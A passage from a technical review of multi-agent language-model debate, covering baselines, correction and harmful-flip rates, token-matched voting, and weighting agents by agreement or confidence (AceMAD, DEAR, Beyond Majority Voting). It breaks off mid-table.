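The control needs the same wording as the debate prompt. On GPQA Diamond, Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when told to "reconsider". The rate also varies widely between models, so each model needs its own baseline. On disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without peers. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1% without peers and 47.8% when it could see its peers' answers.

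Findings differ on whether agents gain more from seeing peers' responses than from reviewing their own. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of ten agents on hard maths and science questions, using Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B. Debate was no more accurate than self-correction and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. But when Li and colleagues gave agents the debate prompt with only their own previous response, those agents scored 1.44 to 4.81 points below agents in peer debate across 12 settings.

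Again, much of that difference depends on ties. Li and colleagues first counted every tie as wrong, and agents revising alone end in ties more often. When they instead gave each tie the credit that a random choice among the tied answers would earn on average, the gap shrank, and results ranged from 1.62 points in favour of debate to 0.38 points against it. Peers had mostly helped the agents settle on one answer, which a tie-breaking rule can do with less computation.

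Another control replaces the peers' messages with text about other questions to test whether the content of the messages matters at all. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) did this in *PACE* with five copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Real debate scored 0.567 and debate with irrelevant messages scored 0.550, a difference of about four questions.

### How much a correct peer can do

Hao and colleagues also measured how an agent responds as more of its peers are correct. They chose 250 questions that a GPT-4o agent had answered incorrectly and whose answers it had not changed during self-reflection. They then showed the agent four constructed peer answers without reasoning.

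| Correct peers out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's accuracy afterwards | 5.6% | 14.0% | 61.2% | 89.2% |

When no peer or only one was correct, three peers agreed on a wrong answer. A single correct peer therefore had little effect against that majority, while two correct peers against two wrong ones persuaded most agents. Between those two cases, the correct answer gained a supporter and the wrong one lost a supporter, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the rise from 14.0% to 61.2%. Every agent also started out wrong, so the figures don't show how many correct agents a wrong majority would have misled.

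The main experiment by Hao and colleagues partly fills this gap. They compared correct agents with wrong agents that had at least one correct peer, adjusting for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. Under the stance-only condition, the wrong agents moved to the correct answer 8.75 points more often than the correct agents moved to a wrong one (95% interval 4.27 to 13.44). GPT-4o thus gave correct answers some extra weight without a designed weighting scheme.

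The group gained nothing from this because many agents had no correct peer to learn from. Of the 1,811 cases in which an agent was wrong and stayed wrong under self-reflection, 49.2% had no correct peer, and only 11.3% had a majority of correct peers. Reweighting can't help an agent whose peers are all wrong, so it's worth counting these cases before designing a weighting scheme.

A weighting scheme also has to do more than identify which agents are easily swayed. Hao and colleagues trained a simple model to predict which agents would adopt a peer's answer, using only information available after the first round. Given one agent that would switch and one that wouldn't, the model rated the first as more likely to switch about 80% of the time. They then took the 20% of agents rated most likely to switch and told them to change their answer only if they could name a concrete reason why their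 first one was wrong. This instruction works like lowering the weight of every peer those agents read.

Within that group, the instruction suppressed both good and bad peer influence. Harmful flips toward a peer's answer fell by 1.44 percentage points, corrections by 2.12, and moves between wrong answers by 5.48. Accuracy changed by −0.77 points, with an interval from −3.46 to +2.02.

Accuracy rose by 14.63 points when Hao and colleagues used the answer key to apply the same instruction only to agents that were correct and at high risk of being misled. Making these agents less likely to change their answers can only help, because they are already correct.

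### The ceiling from an oracle

An oracle shows how much room there is for improvement. In the oracle rule of Choi and colleagues, an agent that gives the correct answer in any round repeats it for the rest of the debate, while agents that are still wrong keep revising.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this rule averaged about 0.82 to 0.84 over the seven benchmarks, depending on the number of rounds and on which agents read each other's responses. Under the same settings, ordinary debate averaged 0.71 to 0.73 and the vote averaged 0.77. On formal logic with five rounds of full exchange, accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.68. The usable rules, Conformist and Follower, reached about 0.76.

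A good weight should not be expected to close most of the gap from 0.77 to 0.84, because the oracle prevents all harmful flips by construction and so keeps even lucky correct answers. Suppose five agents know nothing and guess afresh among four options in every round. After a first answer and three revisions, each has chosen the correct option at least once with probability $1 - 0.75^4 = 0.68$. The oracle would keep that answer, so a majority of the five would be correct on at least 81% of questions, while no real weight could get these agents above 25%.

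Real agents don't guess afresh each time, so luck contributes less to their oracle scores than this, but how much less is unknown. One hint comes from HH-RLHF, which has only two options and on which the ordinary methods score near 0.5. Under the oracle with sparse exchange, accuracy rose from 0.633 after two rounds to 0.660 after five, while ordinary debate stayed below 0.49.

The oracle also locks the agent that is answering, whereas a peer weight changes how strongly other agents' responses influence it. Yoffe and colleagues obtained a more informative ceiling by putting the perfect signal through the mechanism they were testing. If perfect weights delivered this way still don't beat the vote, the designer should replace the mechanism before looking for a better signal.

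For weights that act only on the final vote, the ceiling is the share of questions on which at least one agent gives the correct answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that this share exceeded the accuracy of an ordinary vote by up to 32.3 percentage points, so teams often produced a correct answer and then outvoted it. Luck inflates this ceiling, since ten random guesses among four options include the correct one 94% of the time.

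### Corrections and harmful flips as rates

A change in accuracy combines two opposite movements, so both need reporting. Each should be a rate over the agents that could have made the change:

$$c = \frac{\text{corrections}}{\text{agents that were wrong}}, \qquad h = \frac{\text{harmful flips}}{\text{agents that were correct}}.$$

*HCP-MAD* (2026) describes a debate system designed to use fewer tokens and compares it with ordinary debate on MMLU. It reports transitions as shares of all answers, which makes it hard to see where an improvement comes from. Dividing by the appropriate totals gives the last two columns below.

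| | Corrections, share of all answers | Harmful flips, share of all answers | $c$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 6.11% | 14.85% | 33.3% | 18.2% |
| HCP-MAD | 6.38% | 1.13% | 33.7% | 1.4% |

The two systems correct wrong answers at almost the same rate. Nearly all of the new system's advantage comes from correct agents keeping their answers.

The rates also show why ordinary debate lost accuracy here even though $c$ was larger than $h$. If a share $p$ of agents is correct before a round, average accuracy changes by $(1-p)c - ph$. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the break-even point from this: a round lowers accuracy when

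$$p > \frac{c}{c+h}.$$

The threshold for ordinary debate is 64.7%. The agents started above that, at 81.7%, so they had far more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and accuracy fell to 72.9%. The threshold for HCP-MAD is about 96%.

The threshold is only a rough guide for other questions or later rounds, because it assumes that $c$ and $h$ stay the same however many peers are correct. In the support experiment by Hao and colleagues, an agent's chance of ending up correct rose from 5.6% to 89.2% as its peers changed.

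The same accounting works for the group's answer. In an example from Li and colleagues, three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 MMLU-Pro questions. The majority was correct on 152 questions before debate and on 151 after it. Debate turned 6 of the 152 correct majorities wrong (3.9%) and corrected 5 of the 48 wrong ones (10.4%), so 11 majorities changed between correct and wrong even though the total fell by only one.

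Reporting only the corrections or only the losses from debate can lead to a bad decision. In one set of 6,525 debates among small models, always returning the first vote would have prevented all 251 losses of a correct majority but given up 804 corrections. A designer who counted only the losses would choose this policy.

### Questions where the first majority was wrong

A plain vote usually gets too few questions wrong for them to have much effect on the overall score. In an invented example with 200 questions, the first majority is correct on 150 and wrong on 50.

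| Method | Correct, first majority right (of 150) | Correct, first majority wrong (of 50) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over first answers | 150 | 0 | 75.0% |
| Second look without peers | 144 | 11 | 77.5% |
| Debate, equal weights | 140 | 15 | 77.5% |
| Debate, weighted | 148 | 10 | 79.0% |

By preserving majorities that were already correct, the weights raise overall accuracy by 1.5 points. But accuracy on the 50 hard questions falls from 30% to 20%, slightly below the agents' accuracy without any peers.

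The vote scores zero in the second column because that column covers only the questions it got wrong. Any method that changes some answers will therefore appear to improve on it, even if the changes are random. The useful comparisons are with equal weights and with agents that revise alone, on the same 50 questions.

Batra found a milder version of this pattern in real debates. With Qwen agents, debate raised accuracy from 88.0% at the first vote to 89.2%. But when the first majority was wrong, every agent ended up agreeing on that wrong answer 76% of the time after debate, compared with 54% after reconsidering alone. For Llama agents, the figures were 76% and 43%.

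Reports of how often debate overturns a wrong majority vary widely. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) describes such reversals as relatively rare in logic puzzles. Ferreira and colleagues found that copies of a single model overturned 42.9% of wrong initial majorities, while teams of different models overturned 63.7%. Without the rate for agents that revise alone, neither result shows how much the peers contributed.

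### Equal token budgets

A vote over five first answers uses far fewer tokens than a debate among five agents. If the vote matches the debate, the debate has no advantage. But if the debate scores higher, a larger vote might have done so too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule is that claiming a gain requires a baseline that uses at least as much computation as the debate, while a baseline that uses no more than the debate is enough to rule a gain out.

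With $N$ agents and $T$ rounds of revision, the number of independent answers that cost as much as the debate is

$$k = N(T+1) + T\,N(N-1)\,r.$$

The fair comparison for a debate is a vote over $k$ independent answers. For five agents and two rounds of revision, $k = 15 + 40r$, where $r$ is the written answer's share of all the tokens in one independent call, including the prompt. The agents write 15 responses and read 40, because each of the $N$ agents reads $N-1$ peers in each revision round. If $r$ is 0.2, the vote should be over 23 answers instead of five.

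In the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, debate scored 0.567 on MMLU-Pro using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 answers scored 0.581 using 13,982. With equal token use, the estimated gap (debate minus voting) was −0.015, with an interval from −0.065 to +0.035, so debate could be anywhere from 6.5 points worse to 3.5 points better.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the system was compared with a vote or similar baseline. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this proportion doesn't describe the whole field.

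The budget should include the tokens that agents read as well as those they write. In the debates of Ferreira and colleagues, agents wrote about as many tokens as the nine-sample vote required, but the total was 3.4 times as large. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) matches only generated tokens, and finds that debate beats a single agent given more room to reason but does no better than voting. If a scheme uses a judge model to score every response, the budget should include the judge's tokens too.

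### Intervals and sample size

Reliably detecting a gain of one or two points takes many questions. In the invented example, the weighted debate correctly answered 8 questions that the equal-weight debate got wrong, and missed 5 that it got right, assuming that no other answers changed. The 95% interval for the 1.5-point gain runs from about −2 to +5 points. The drop on the hard questions involves only five answers, so it could also be due to chance.

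Choi and colleagues used between 100 and 300 questions per benchmark, and 126 for formal logic. An accuracy near 0.54 on 126 questions has a margin of error of almost nine points. Their 23-point gap between debate and the vote on arithmetic is clear, but most of the smaller differences could be noise. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beats voting only slightly on average, and that many wins and losses cancel out.

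A confidence interval for the difference between two methods should be paired, meaning that both are compared on the same questions. A common way to calculate one is the bootstrap, which resamples the questions thousands of times and recalculates the difference each time. It should resample whole questions rather than individual answers, because the agents' answers to the same question aren't independent.

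Testing a weighting scheme on stronger models takes more questions because their agents disagree less often. GPT-4o agents disagreed on 1,048 of Hao and colleagues' 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents disagreed on only 141. In the debates run by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini each lost a correct majority on only one of 200 questions. A 200-question test could hardly detect the benefit of a weight that prevented every such loss.

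## Weighting by agreement among the agents

Agreement among the agents is the easiest signal of correctness to obtain, because the system already holds every answer and needs no further model calls, confidence scores or records of past performance. Agreement is also informative when agents err independently. If five such agents are each right with probability 0.6 on a two-option question, an agent in the majority is right about 70% of the time and an agent in the minority about 36% of the time. But a plain vote already uses this information, so a weight based on agreement must extract more from it to improve on the vote.

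### Following the last majority

The Conformist and Follower rules of Choi and colleagues use the previous round's majority answer to guide each revision. A Conformist agent that gave the majority answer keeps its response, while the others read their peers' responses and revise as usual. A Follower agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise revises as usual.

If three of five agents say A and two say B, the Conformist rule freezes the three agents' answers, so A keeps its majority in every later round, whatever the other two say. Under this rule, debate can change the result only when no answer wins more than half of the first vote.

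The table shows accuracy for five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, after five rounds in which every agent read every other.

| | Plain debate | Conformist | Follower | Vote, no debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.670 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| GSM8K | 0.833 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.940 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 0.805 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.794 |
| MMLU, formal logic | 0.500 | 0.508 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
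| HellaSwag | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.843 | 0.850 | 0.853 | 0.830 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.507 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.487 |
| Average | 0.7084 | 0.7524 | 0.7577 | 0.7691 |

Both rules beat plain debate, but about nine tenths or more of the gain comes from arithmetic and GSM8K. On those two benchmarks, the vote before debate was right at least 94% of the time and plain debate then turned many correct answers into wrong ones, so the rules mostly limit the damage done by debate. Over the other five benchmarks, plain debate and the vote both average 0.691, Conformist 0.693 and Follower 0.698. Those differences are too small to mean much. Choi and colleagues also tried fewer rounds and sparser communication among the agents, but the two rules averaged between about 0.74 and 0.76 throughout, always below the 0.7691 of a vote with no debate.

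The Conformist rule scored 0.89 on arithmetic and the vote scored 0.99, which is odd because the rule can't lose a correct answer that three of the five agents gave first. Either the correct answer often won the first vote with only two supporters, or the two methods started from different first answers. On HH-RLHF, which has only two options, the rule and the vote should agree exactly, but they differ by a point. That suggests that the methods started from different answers or that the scorer couldn't read some answers.

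The Conformist rule protects the agents' first majority answer as strongly when it is wrong as when it is right. For the five independent agents in the opening example, that answer is right 68% of the time, so the rule protects an error in the other 32% of cases.

The Follower rule constrains the agents less, because most of them still generate a new response. Suppose these new responses are again independent and right with probability 0.6. Each agent is then right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72 after a correct majority, and 0.42 after a wrong one. A vote after this round is right about 70% of the time, slightly better than the first vote. But the round requires three or four new responses on average, and a plain vote over the original five answers and just three new ones would be right about 71% of the time.

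If the agents share a misconception and are each right with probability 0.4, the proportions reverse and the Conformist rule protects an error 68% of the time. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), an evaluation of debate methods across nine models, identifies such "collective delusion" as the main cause of failed debates. Counting the agents who agree on a single question can't distinguish a shared misconception from shared knowledge, so several designers have looked for more information in the pattern of agreement.

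### Who usually agrees with whom

Agreement over many questions can reveal which agents are more accurate, even without an answer key. *Beyond Majority Voting* calls this second-order information, as opposed to the agents' accuracies, which are first-order. Suppose two agents have accuracies $x_i$ and $x_j$ on questions with $K$ options, err independently and have no preference among the wrong options. They agree with probability

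$$x_i x_j + \frac{(1-x_i)(1-x_j)}{K-1}.$$

Three agents might answer two-option questions, with agents 1 and 2 agreeing 68% of the time and each agreeing with agent 3 56% of the time. If all three do better than guessing, the only accuracies that fit are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The system can then put these estimates into the log-odds formula for the best voting weights, which gives 1.39, 1.39 and 0.41.

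One method in *Beyond Majority Voting* estimates accuracies in this way. Another combines the agents' answers using a simpler rule, provisionally treats the results as correct, and scores each agent against them.

The simpler rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity, reverses an idea from research on human crowds. In 2017 Prelec and colleagues proposed choosing the answer that is more common than the crowd predicts. This "surprisingly popular" rule works well when a mistake is widespread, because people tend to underestimate how many others know the truth. For language models, *Beyond Majority Voting* computes an answer's expected popularity from past agreement instead of asking the agents to predict it.

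With two options, the formulas reduce to ordinary weighted votes. Let $r_j$ be the rate at which agent $j$ agrees with its peers, averaged over those peers. The surprisingly popular rule is equivalent to giving agent $j$ a weight of $1 - r_j$, so agents that usually dissent count for more. The inverse rule gives it a weight of $r_j$, so agents that usually agree count for more.

*Beyond Majority Voting* gives an example with two agents that are always right and two that guess. The accurate agents have an average agreement rate of 2/3, and the guessers 1/2. When both guessers are wrong, a plain vote is tied. The inverse rule then gives the right answer a score of 1.33 and the wrong answer 1.00, so it picks the right one. The surprisingly popular rule gives them 0.67 and 1.00, so it picks the wrong one. Over all cases, the inverse rule is right 100% of the time, the plain vote 87.5% and the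 surprisingly popular rule 75%.

The paper also proves that the correct answer's expected lead is largest under the inverse rule and smallest under the surprisingly popular rule, if errors are independent and no agent does worse than guessing. A larger expected lead doesn't always mean higher accuracy. When the agents are copies of one model, which all have the same agreement rate, and the question has two options, the three rules reduce to a plain vote.

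The experiments used different models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, all from 2024), and each answered once, without debate. The tasks were MMLU, UltraFeedback (choosing the preferred of two responses) and ARMMAN (predicting which women will drop out of a telephone health programme for mothers).

| Accuracy | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 72.21% | 89.32% | 85.24% |
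| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 73.26% | 90.01% | 85.78% |
| Log-odds weights from estimated accuracies | 73.66% | 90.37% | 85.78% |
| Best single model | 73.14% | 91.02% | 85.32% |

The gains are modest, but the calculation takes only seconds once the answers exist. On MMLU, using the best model alone would have done better than weighting, though a designer without an answer key might not know which model that is. Adding four weaker models lowered accuracy on MMLU to 87.19% for the plain vote and 88.64% for the better of the two log-odds methods, so weighting reduced the harm from weak agents but didn't remove it.

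A harder test used the 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. The plain vote scored 17.23%, the inverse rule 18.66% and the log-odds weights 24.79%. At most two models can be correct on these questions, so the plain vote can be right only by winning a tie. Unless one model outweighs two others combined, the weights can improve on that score only by breaking ties better, and a correct model still loses to a larger group that agrees on a wrong answer.

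Correlated errors can make the estimates badly wrong. Suppose agents 1 and 2 always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time, while agent 3 answers independently and is right 80% of the time. Agent 3 then agrees with each of the others on 56% of questions. The fitted accuracies are 1.00 for agents 1 and 2 and 0.56 for agent 3, so the method rates the best agent lowest, only slightly above chance.

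*Beyond Majority Voting* extends its theory to questions of varying difficulty, which make agents succeed and fail together. But even the hardest question in this extension only reduces every agent to guessing and never draws them toward a particular wrong answer, so the extension leaves out shared misconceptions. Because debate makes the agents' answers less independent, the weights are best estimated from their first answers.

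### Forecasting what peers will answer

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, try to find a lone correct agent when the majority shares a misconception. They reason that an agent that knows the right answer may also recognise the tempting mistake, and so predict that its peers will make it. Agents that have made the mistake don't recognise it and expect everyone to agree. How well an agent predicts its peers' answers could therefore show whether it understands the question.

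Their system, AceMAD, runs an ordinary debate and adds a private forecast in each round:

1. Each agent writes an argument after reading the debate so far.
2. Before reading its peers' new arguments, it states the probability $p_i(y)$ it assigns to each answer $y$, and a forecast $\hat q_i$ of the average probabilities its peers will state.
3. The system compares the forecast with the actual average, $\bar Q_{-i}$, and computes a score.
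4. It multiplies the agent's weight by a number that grows with the score.

In symbols, the score and the new weight are

$$S_i = 1 - \lVert \hat q_i - \bar Q_{-i}\rVert^2, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i\,e^{\eta S_i},$$

where $\eta$ is 2 in the experiments. The double bars mean squaring the error for each option and adding the squares, a measure known as the Brier score. An agent does best on average by forecasting the mean it truly expects, so it has no reason to shade its forecast. After the last round, the system chooses the answer with the largest total of $w_i^2\,p_i(y)$. The weights affect only this final choice, and every argument reaches the other agents unweighted.

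Suppose four agents assign a probability of 0.9 to a wrong answer and a fifth assigns it 0.1. The four predict that every agent will agree with them, while the fifth correctly predicts that the others will disagree with it.

| | Each of the four wrong agents | The correct agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own belief in the wrong answer | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Forecast of peers' average belief in it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Peers' actual average | 0.7 | 0.9 |
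| Score | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The correct agent's weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.16}$, or 1.17, relative to each wrong agent's weight in each round. After three rounds, its squared weight is 2.6 times that of each wrong agent. This ratio must exceed 4 for the correct agent to outweigh all four wrong agents combined, so the wrong answer still wins. After five rounds, the ratio is 4.95 and the right answer wins, if no agent has changed its answer.

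A serious weakness of this method is that the scores don't depend on which answer is correct. If the four agents are right and the fifth is wrong but predicts that they will disagree with it, the scores are the same as before and the fifth still gains weight. The method helps only if dissenters who predict the majority's answer are right more often than the majority. It also gives a correct agent no advantage if the mistaken agents predict its dissent and forecast equally well, or if the correct agent doesn't predict its peers' mistake.

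*Breaking the Martingale Curse* (ICML 2026) proves that the group's weighted belief drifts toward the truth. The result depends on assuming that the correct agent forecasts its peers' average perfectly, that the others don't, and that the resulting gap in scores persists in every round. The proof also requires a small $\eta$, and the permitted size shrinks as one side comes to dominate the weights. It holds each agent's own belief fixed, so the drift comes entirely from moving weight between agents, and the proof doesn't show that the debate corrects any of them.

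The design of the experiments also favours the method in several ways. Liu and colleagues selected questions that a single agent answered correctly at most once in five attempts, then checked by hand that the failures came from systematic misconceptions. A rule that favours dissent is likely to help on such questions.

They also assigned the roles in advance. They set four of the five agents to answer with little randomness and prompted them to trust common knowledge and consensus. They gave the fifth more randomness and prompted it to look for misconceptions and suspect that the majority might be wrong. The request for a forecast also included a warning that agents with the first kind of prompt might fall for common misconceptions. The fifth agent's skill at forecasting may therefore come as much from the prompts as from any knowledge of the answer.

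| Average accuracy over six selected question sets | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20.05% | 52.82% |
| Plain vote | 18.96% | 43.28% |
| Best ordinary debate | 29.61% | 47.51% |
| AceMAD, two rounds | 39.01% | 62.72% |
| AceMAD, three rounds | 43.25% | 60.58% |
| AceMAD, five rounds | 40.82% | 52.98% |

Liu and colleagues report an average score of 49.92% for GPT-4o-mini with three rounds, but the six scores behind that figure average 43.25%. This reduces the gain over the best ordinary debate from the reported 20.3 points to about 13.6. The gain is still large, but it varies greatly between tasks. On logic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-4o-mini improved from 47.24% to 78.28%, while on law questions from MMLU-Pro it stayed at 8.72%.

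Results also vary widely with the number of rounds. On medical exam questions, Qwen3-235B scored 69.68% after two rounds, 27.10% after three and 42.26% after five. The best ordinary debate scored 60.97%. With Llama-3.1-8B, tested on three of the sets, the average gain over the best ordinary debate was only 2.6 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that small models are worse at predicting their peers.

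How much of the improvement comes from the weights is unclear. In the worked example, two rounds are far too few for a lone correct agent to outweigh four others, yet GPT-4o-mini gained over 25 points on the logic tasks after two rounds. The sceptical agent may have persuaded its peers rather than outweighed them. Liu and colleagues found that the full system beat versions with equal weights or with weights based on each agent's own confidence. But they describe the equal-weight version as standard debate, so that comparison may not separate the effect of the weights from that of the assigned roles.

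Complete benchmarks, where most majorities are right, are the most useful test for someone choosing a method. AceMAD scored 85.07% against 81.06% for ordinary debate on ARC-Challenge (school science questions), and 53.41% against 49.15% on LogiQA (logic questions). Despite the concern about contrarians, AceMAD showed no net loss against ordinary debate on either benchmark. However, Liu and colleagues don't report how a plain vote scores on the complete benchmarks, and ordinary debate often scores lower than a plain vote.

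### Learning whom each agent should read

The methods above apply a fixed formula to agreement. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, instead train a controller to decide which agents should read each other as the debate proceeds. Their system, DEAR, leaves the language models unchanged and gives each response a weight of one or zero for each reader.

After each round, a separate text encoder, a model that turns text into lists of numbers, measures how similar each pair of agents is in conclusion and in reasoning. DEAR averages the two measures into a score $e_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. With $V$ agents, it then calculates

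$$b_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}}, \qquad u_i = \frac{V}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}}.$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s tendency to consult agent $j$, and $u_i$ is agent $i$'s uncertainty. If two of three agents have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.5 to the third, each of the two has an uncertainty of 0.68. The third has a higher uncertainty, 0.75, because it is less similar to its peers.

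One small network takes these numbers and chooses which peers each agent reads in the next round. A second network adjusts the randomness of each agent's response. Wu and colleagues trained both by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on whether the final answer was correct. Unlike the other methods here, DEAR therefore needs questions with known answers for training, although it doesn't need the answer during a debate.

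A transcript selected for the DEAR paper shows the method's intended effect on a GPQA Diamond question. The task is to find how many loops a physics diagram contains, given a formula with the factor $1/(4\pi)^6$. One agent correctly answers three, while the other two take the exponent as the number of loops and answer six. DEAR lets the correct agent reconsider without reading its peers' responses, and lets the other two read every agent's response. One of those two then responds that each loop contributes $1/(4\pi)^2$, so six divided by two gives three loops. In the next round, the last agent also changes its answer to three.

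Wu and colleagues measured this more generally by tracking agents that disagreed with the current majority. Their rate of harmful conformity is the share of correct minority answers that change to a wrong majority answer in the next round. Beneficial conformity is the share of wrong minority answers that change to a correct majority answer. The table compares ordinary debate with DEAR for three agents that all use Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025.

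| | Harmful conformity, debate → DEAR | Beneficial conformity, debate → DEAR | Accuracy, debate → DEAR | Accuracy, plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3% → 12.5% | 65.2% → 84.2% | 93.5% → 94.0% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500 | 51.4% → 18.3% | 73.9% → 82.5% | 76.3% → 85.0% | 74.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.5% → 14.2% | 74.5% → 94.5% | 90.0% → 93.3% | 91.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% → 18.3% | 79.3% → 86.7% | 68.8% → 80.8% | 74.0% |

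Both rates improve on all four datasets, so DEAR does more than stop agents from changing their answers. But accuracy on GSM8K rose by only half a percentage point, or two questions out of 400. Wu and colleagues don't report how many minority answers each rate is based on. With three agents, a minority is always one agent against two that agree, and there may be few such cases on an easy benchmark.

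DEAR also beat voting. On four maths benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.3% with DEAR, 65.2% with a vote among three agents and 66.6% with a vote over 16 answers. DEAR used 10,900 tokens per question and the larger vote used 23,700, so extra computation can't explain the gain. On four question-answering benchmarks, DEAR averaged 73.7%, the smaller vote 68.2% and the larger vote 66.9%.

What the controller learned is less clear. The uncertainty and consultation scores can't directly identify the correct side, because they are the same whether the two agreeing agents are right or the third one is. The controller could have learned that some patterns of similarity more often accompany correct answers. It also receives a code for each agent, and each agent keeps a distinct persona, such as a fact checker or a careful reader. It may therefore have learned which personas to give more weight to, which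 is closer to weighting by past performance than by agreement.

The controller's training carries over to other kinds of question, with some loss. With GPT-4o-mini, a controller trained on science questions scored 76.0% on MATH-500, compared with 79.8% for one trained on maths and 64.8% for ordinary debate. The maths-trained controller scored 76.0% on TruthfulQA, compared with 83.5% for one trained on science questions and 72.0% for ordinary debate.

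Wu and colleagues also tested DEAR with two newer models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DEAR raised average accuracy from 49.3% to 62.6% on three maths benchmarks and from 61.7% to 68.3% on three question-answering benchmarks. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the average rose from 51.1% to 58.4% on the maths benchmarks and from 72.0% to 78.7% on the question-answering benchmarks. Each benchmark had 100 questions or fewer. They compared DEAR only with other debate methods, so it is unknown whether DEAR beats a plain vote with these models.

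## Weighting by confidence

When two agents agree and a third dissents, the pattern of agreement doesn't show which side is right. Weighting each response by its own confidence score can give a lone correct agent more influence than two hesitant peers. In ordinary debate, an agent that starts out as the only correct one often fails to bring the others to its answer. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, examined debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 on questions from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. When only one model started out right, fewer than half of the debates ended with both models giving the right answer.

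A designer has to choose where the score comes from, how to calibrate it, and how it reaches the other agents.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest way to get an agent's confidence is to ask the agent for it. Zhu and colleagues ask for a whole number from 0 to 10, and Lin and Hooi ask for one from 0 to 100. This works with any model that accepts text, but the number may not match the agent's accuracy.

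A second source is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. For an answer of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, Lin and Hooi also test

$$c = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}.$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets a score of $c = \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. *Hear Both Sides* uses the uncertainty score $-\log c$, which gives the same ranking of answers from most to least confident. Because the model writes its answer after its reasoning, $c$ partly reflects how strongly the reasoning points to that answer. If the reasoning leads to a wrong answer, the model may still give that answer a probability near 1.

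The third source is agreement across samples, which is how often the same answer recurs when the model is asked a question several times. Zhu and colleagues used this method to produce initial training targets and compared it with stated confidence on hard questions. The table shows the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

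| Source of the score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.644 | 0.576 |
| Stated, after training | 0.763 | 0.754 |
| Agreement across samples | 0.852 | 0.855 |

Agreement across samples does best, but it requires extra model calls. It also adds little new information when the agents are copies of one model, because weighting an answer by how often the model repeats it is much like holding a larger vote. All six figures pool different questions, so they may partly reflect how well each measure separates easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help an agent choose between peers on the same question.

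### Overconfidence and calibration

Language models tend to state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Lin and Hooi tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-4 on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH (competition mathematics). The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 14 to 29 percentage points.

They tried three corrections, each fitted to questions with known answers:

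- Platt scaling passes the raw score $s$ through a curve, $1/(1+e^{-(As+B)})$, with $A$ and $B$ chosen to match observed accuracy.
- Histogram binning sorts scores into ranges and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its range.
- Temperature scaling flattens or sharpens the model's token probabilities, so it works only for scores based on those probabilities.

Platt scaling reduced the gap for stated scores to between 0.5 and 8.8 points, measured on the same questions used to fit it.

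A correction fitted to one task may fail on another. GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence scores were off by 13.8 points on MMLU and 28.8 on MATH. Its accuracy was about 76% on MMLU and 60% on MATH, so if the gaps were all overconfidence, its average score was roughly 90% on both. A correction that lowers 90% to 76% would still leave the MATH scores about 15 points too high. Lin and Hooi fitted a separate correction for each benchmark, mostly with 1,000 labelled questions, and didn't test whether any transferred. The obvious remedy is to recalibrate on labelled questions from the new task. Jin and colleagues instead estimate a peer's reliability from similar past debates, which also requires known answers.

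Calibration matters most when the agents are different models. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time when it gives a confidence of 0.9, while another is right 80% of the time when it gives 0.8. Calibrating each model separately reverses their order. When the agents are copies of one model, Platt scaling applies the same increasing function to every score, so it changes the distances between scores but not their order.

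### One confident agent against two hesitant ones

Those distances can decide the result. Suppose three agents answer a question with two options. One chooses A with a confidence of 0.95, and the other two each choose B with a confidence of 0.6.

| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
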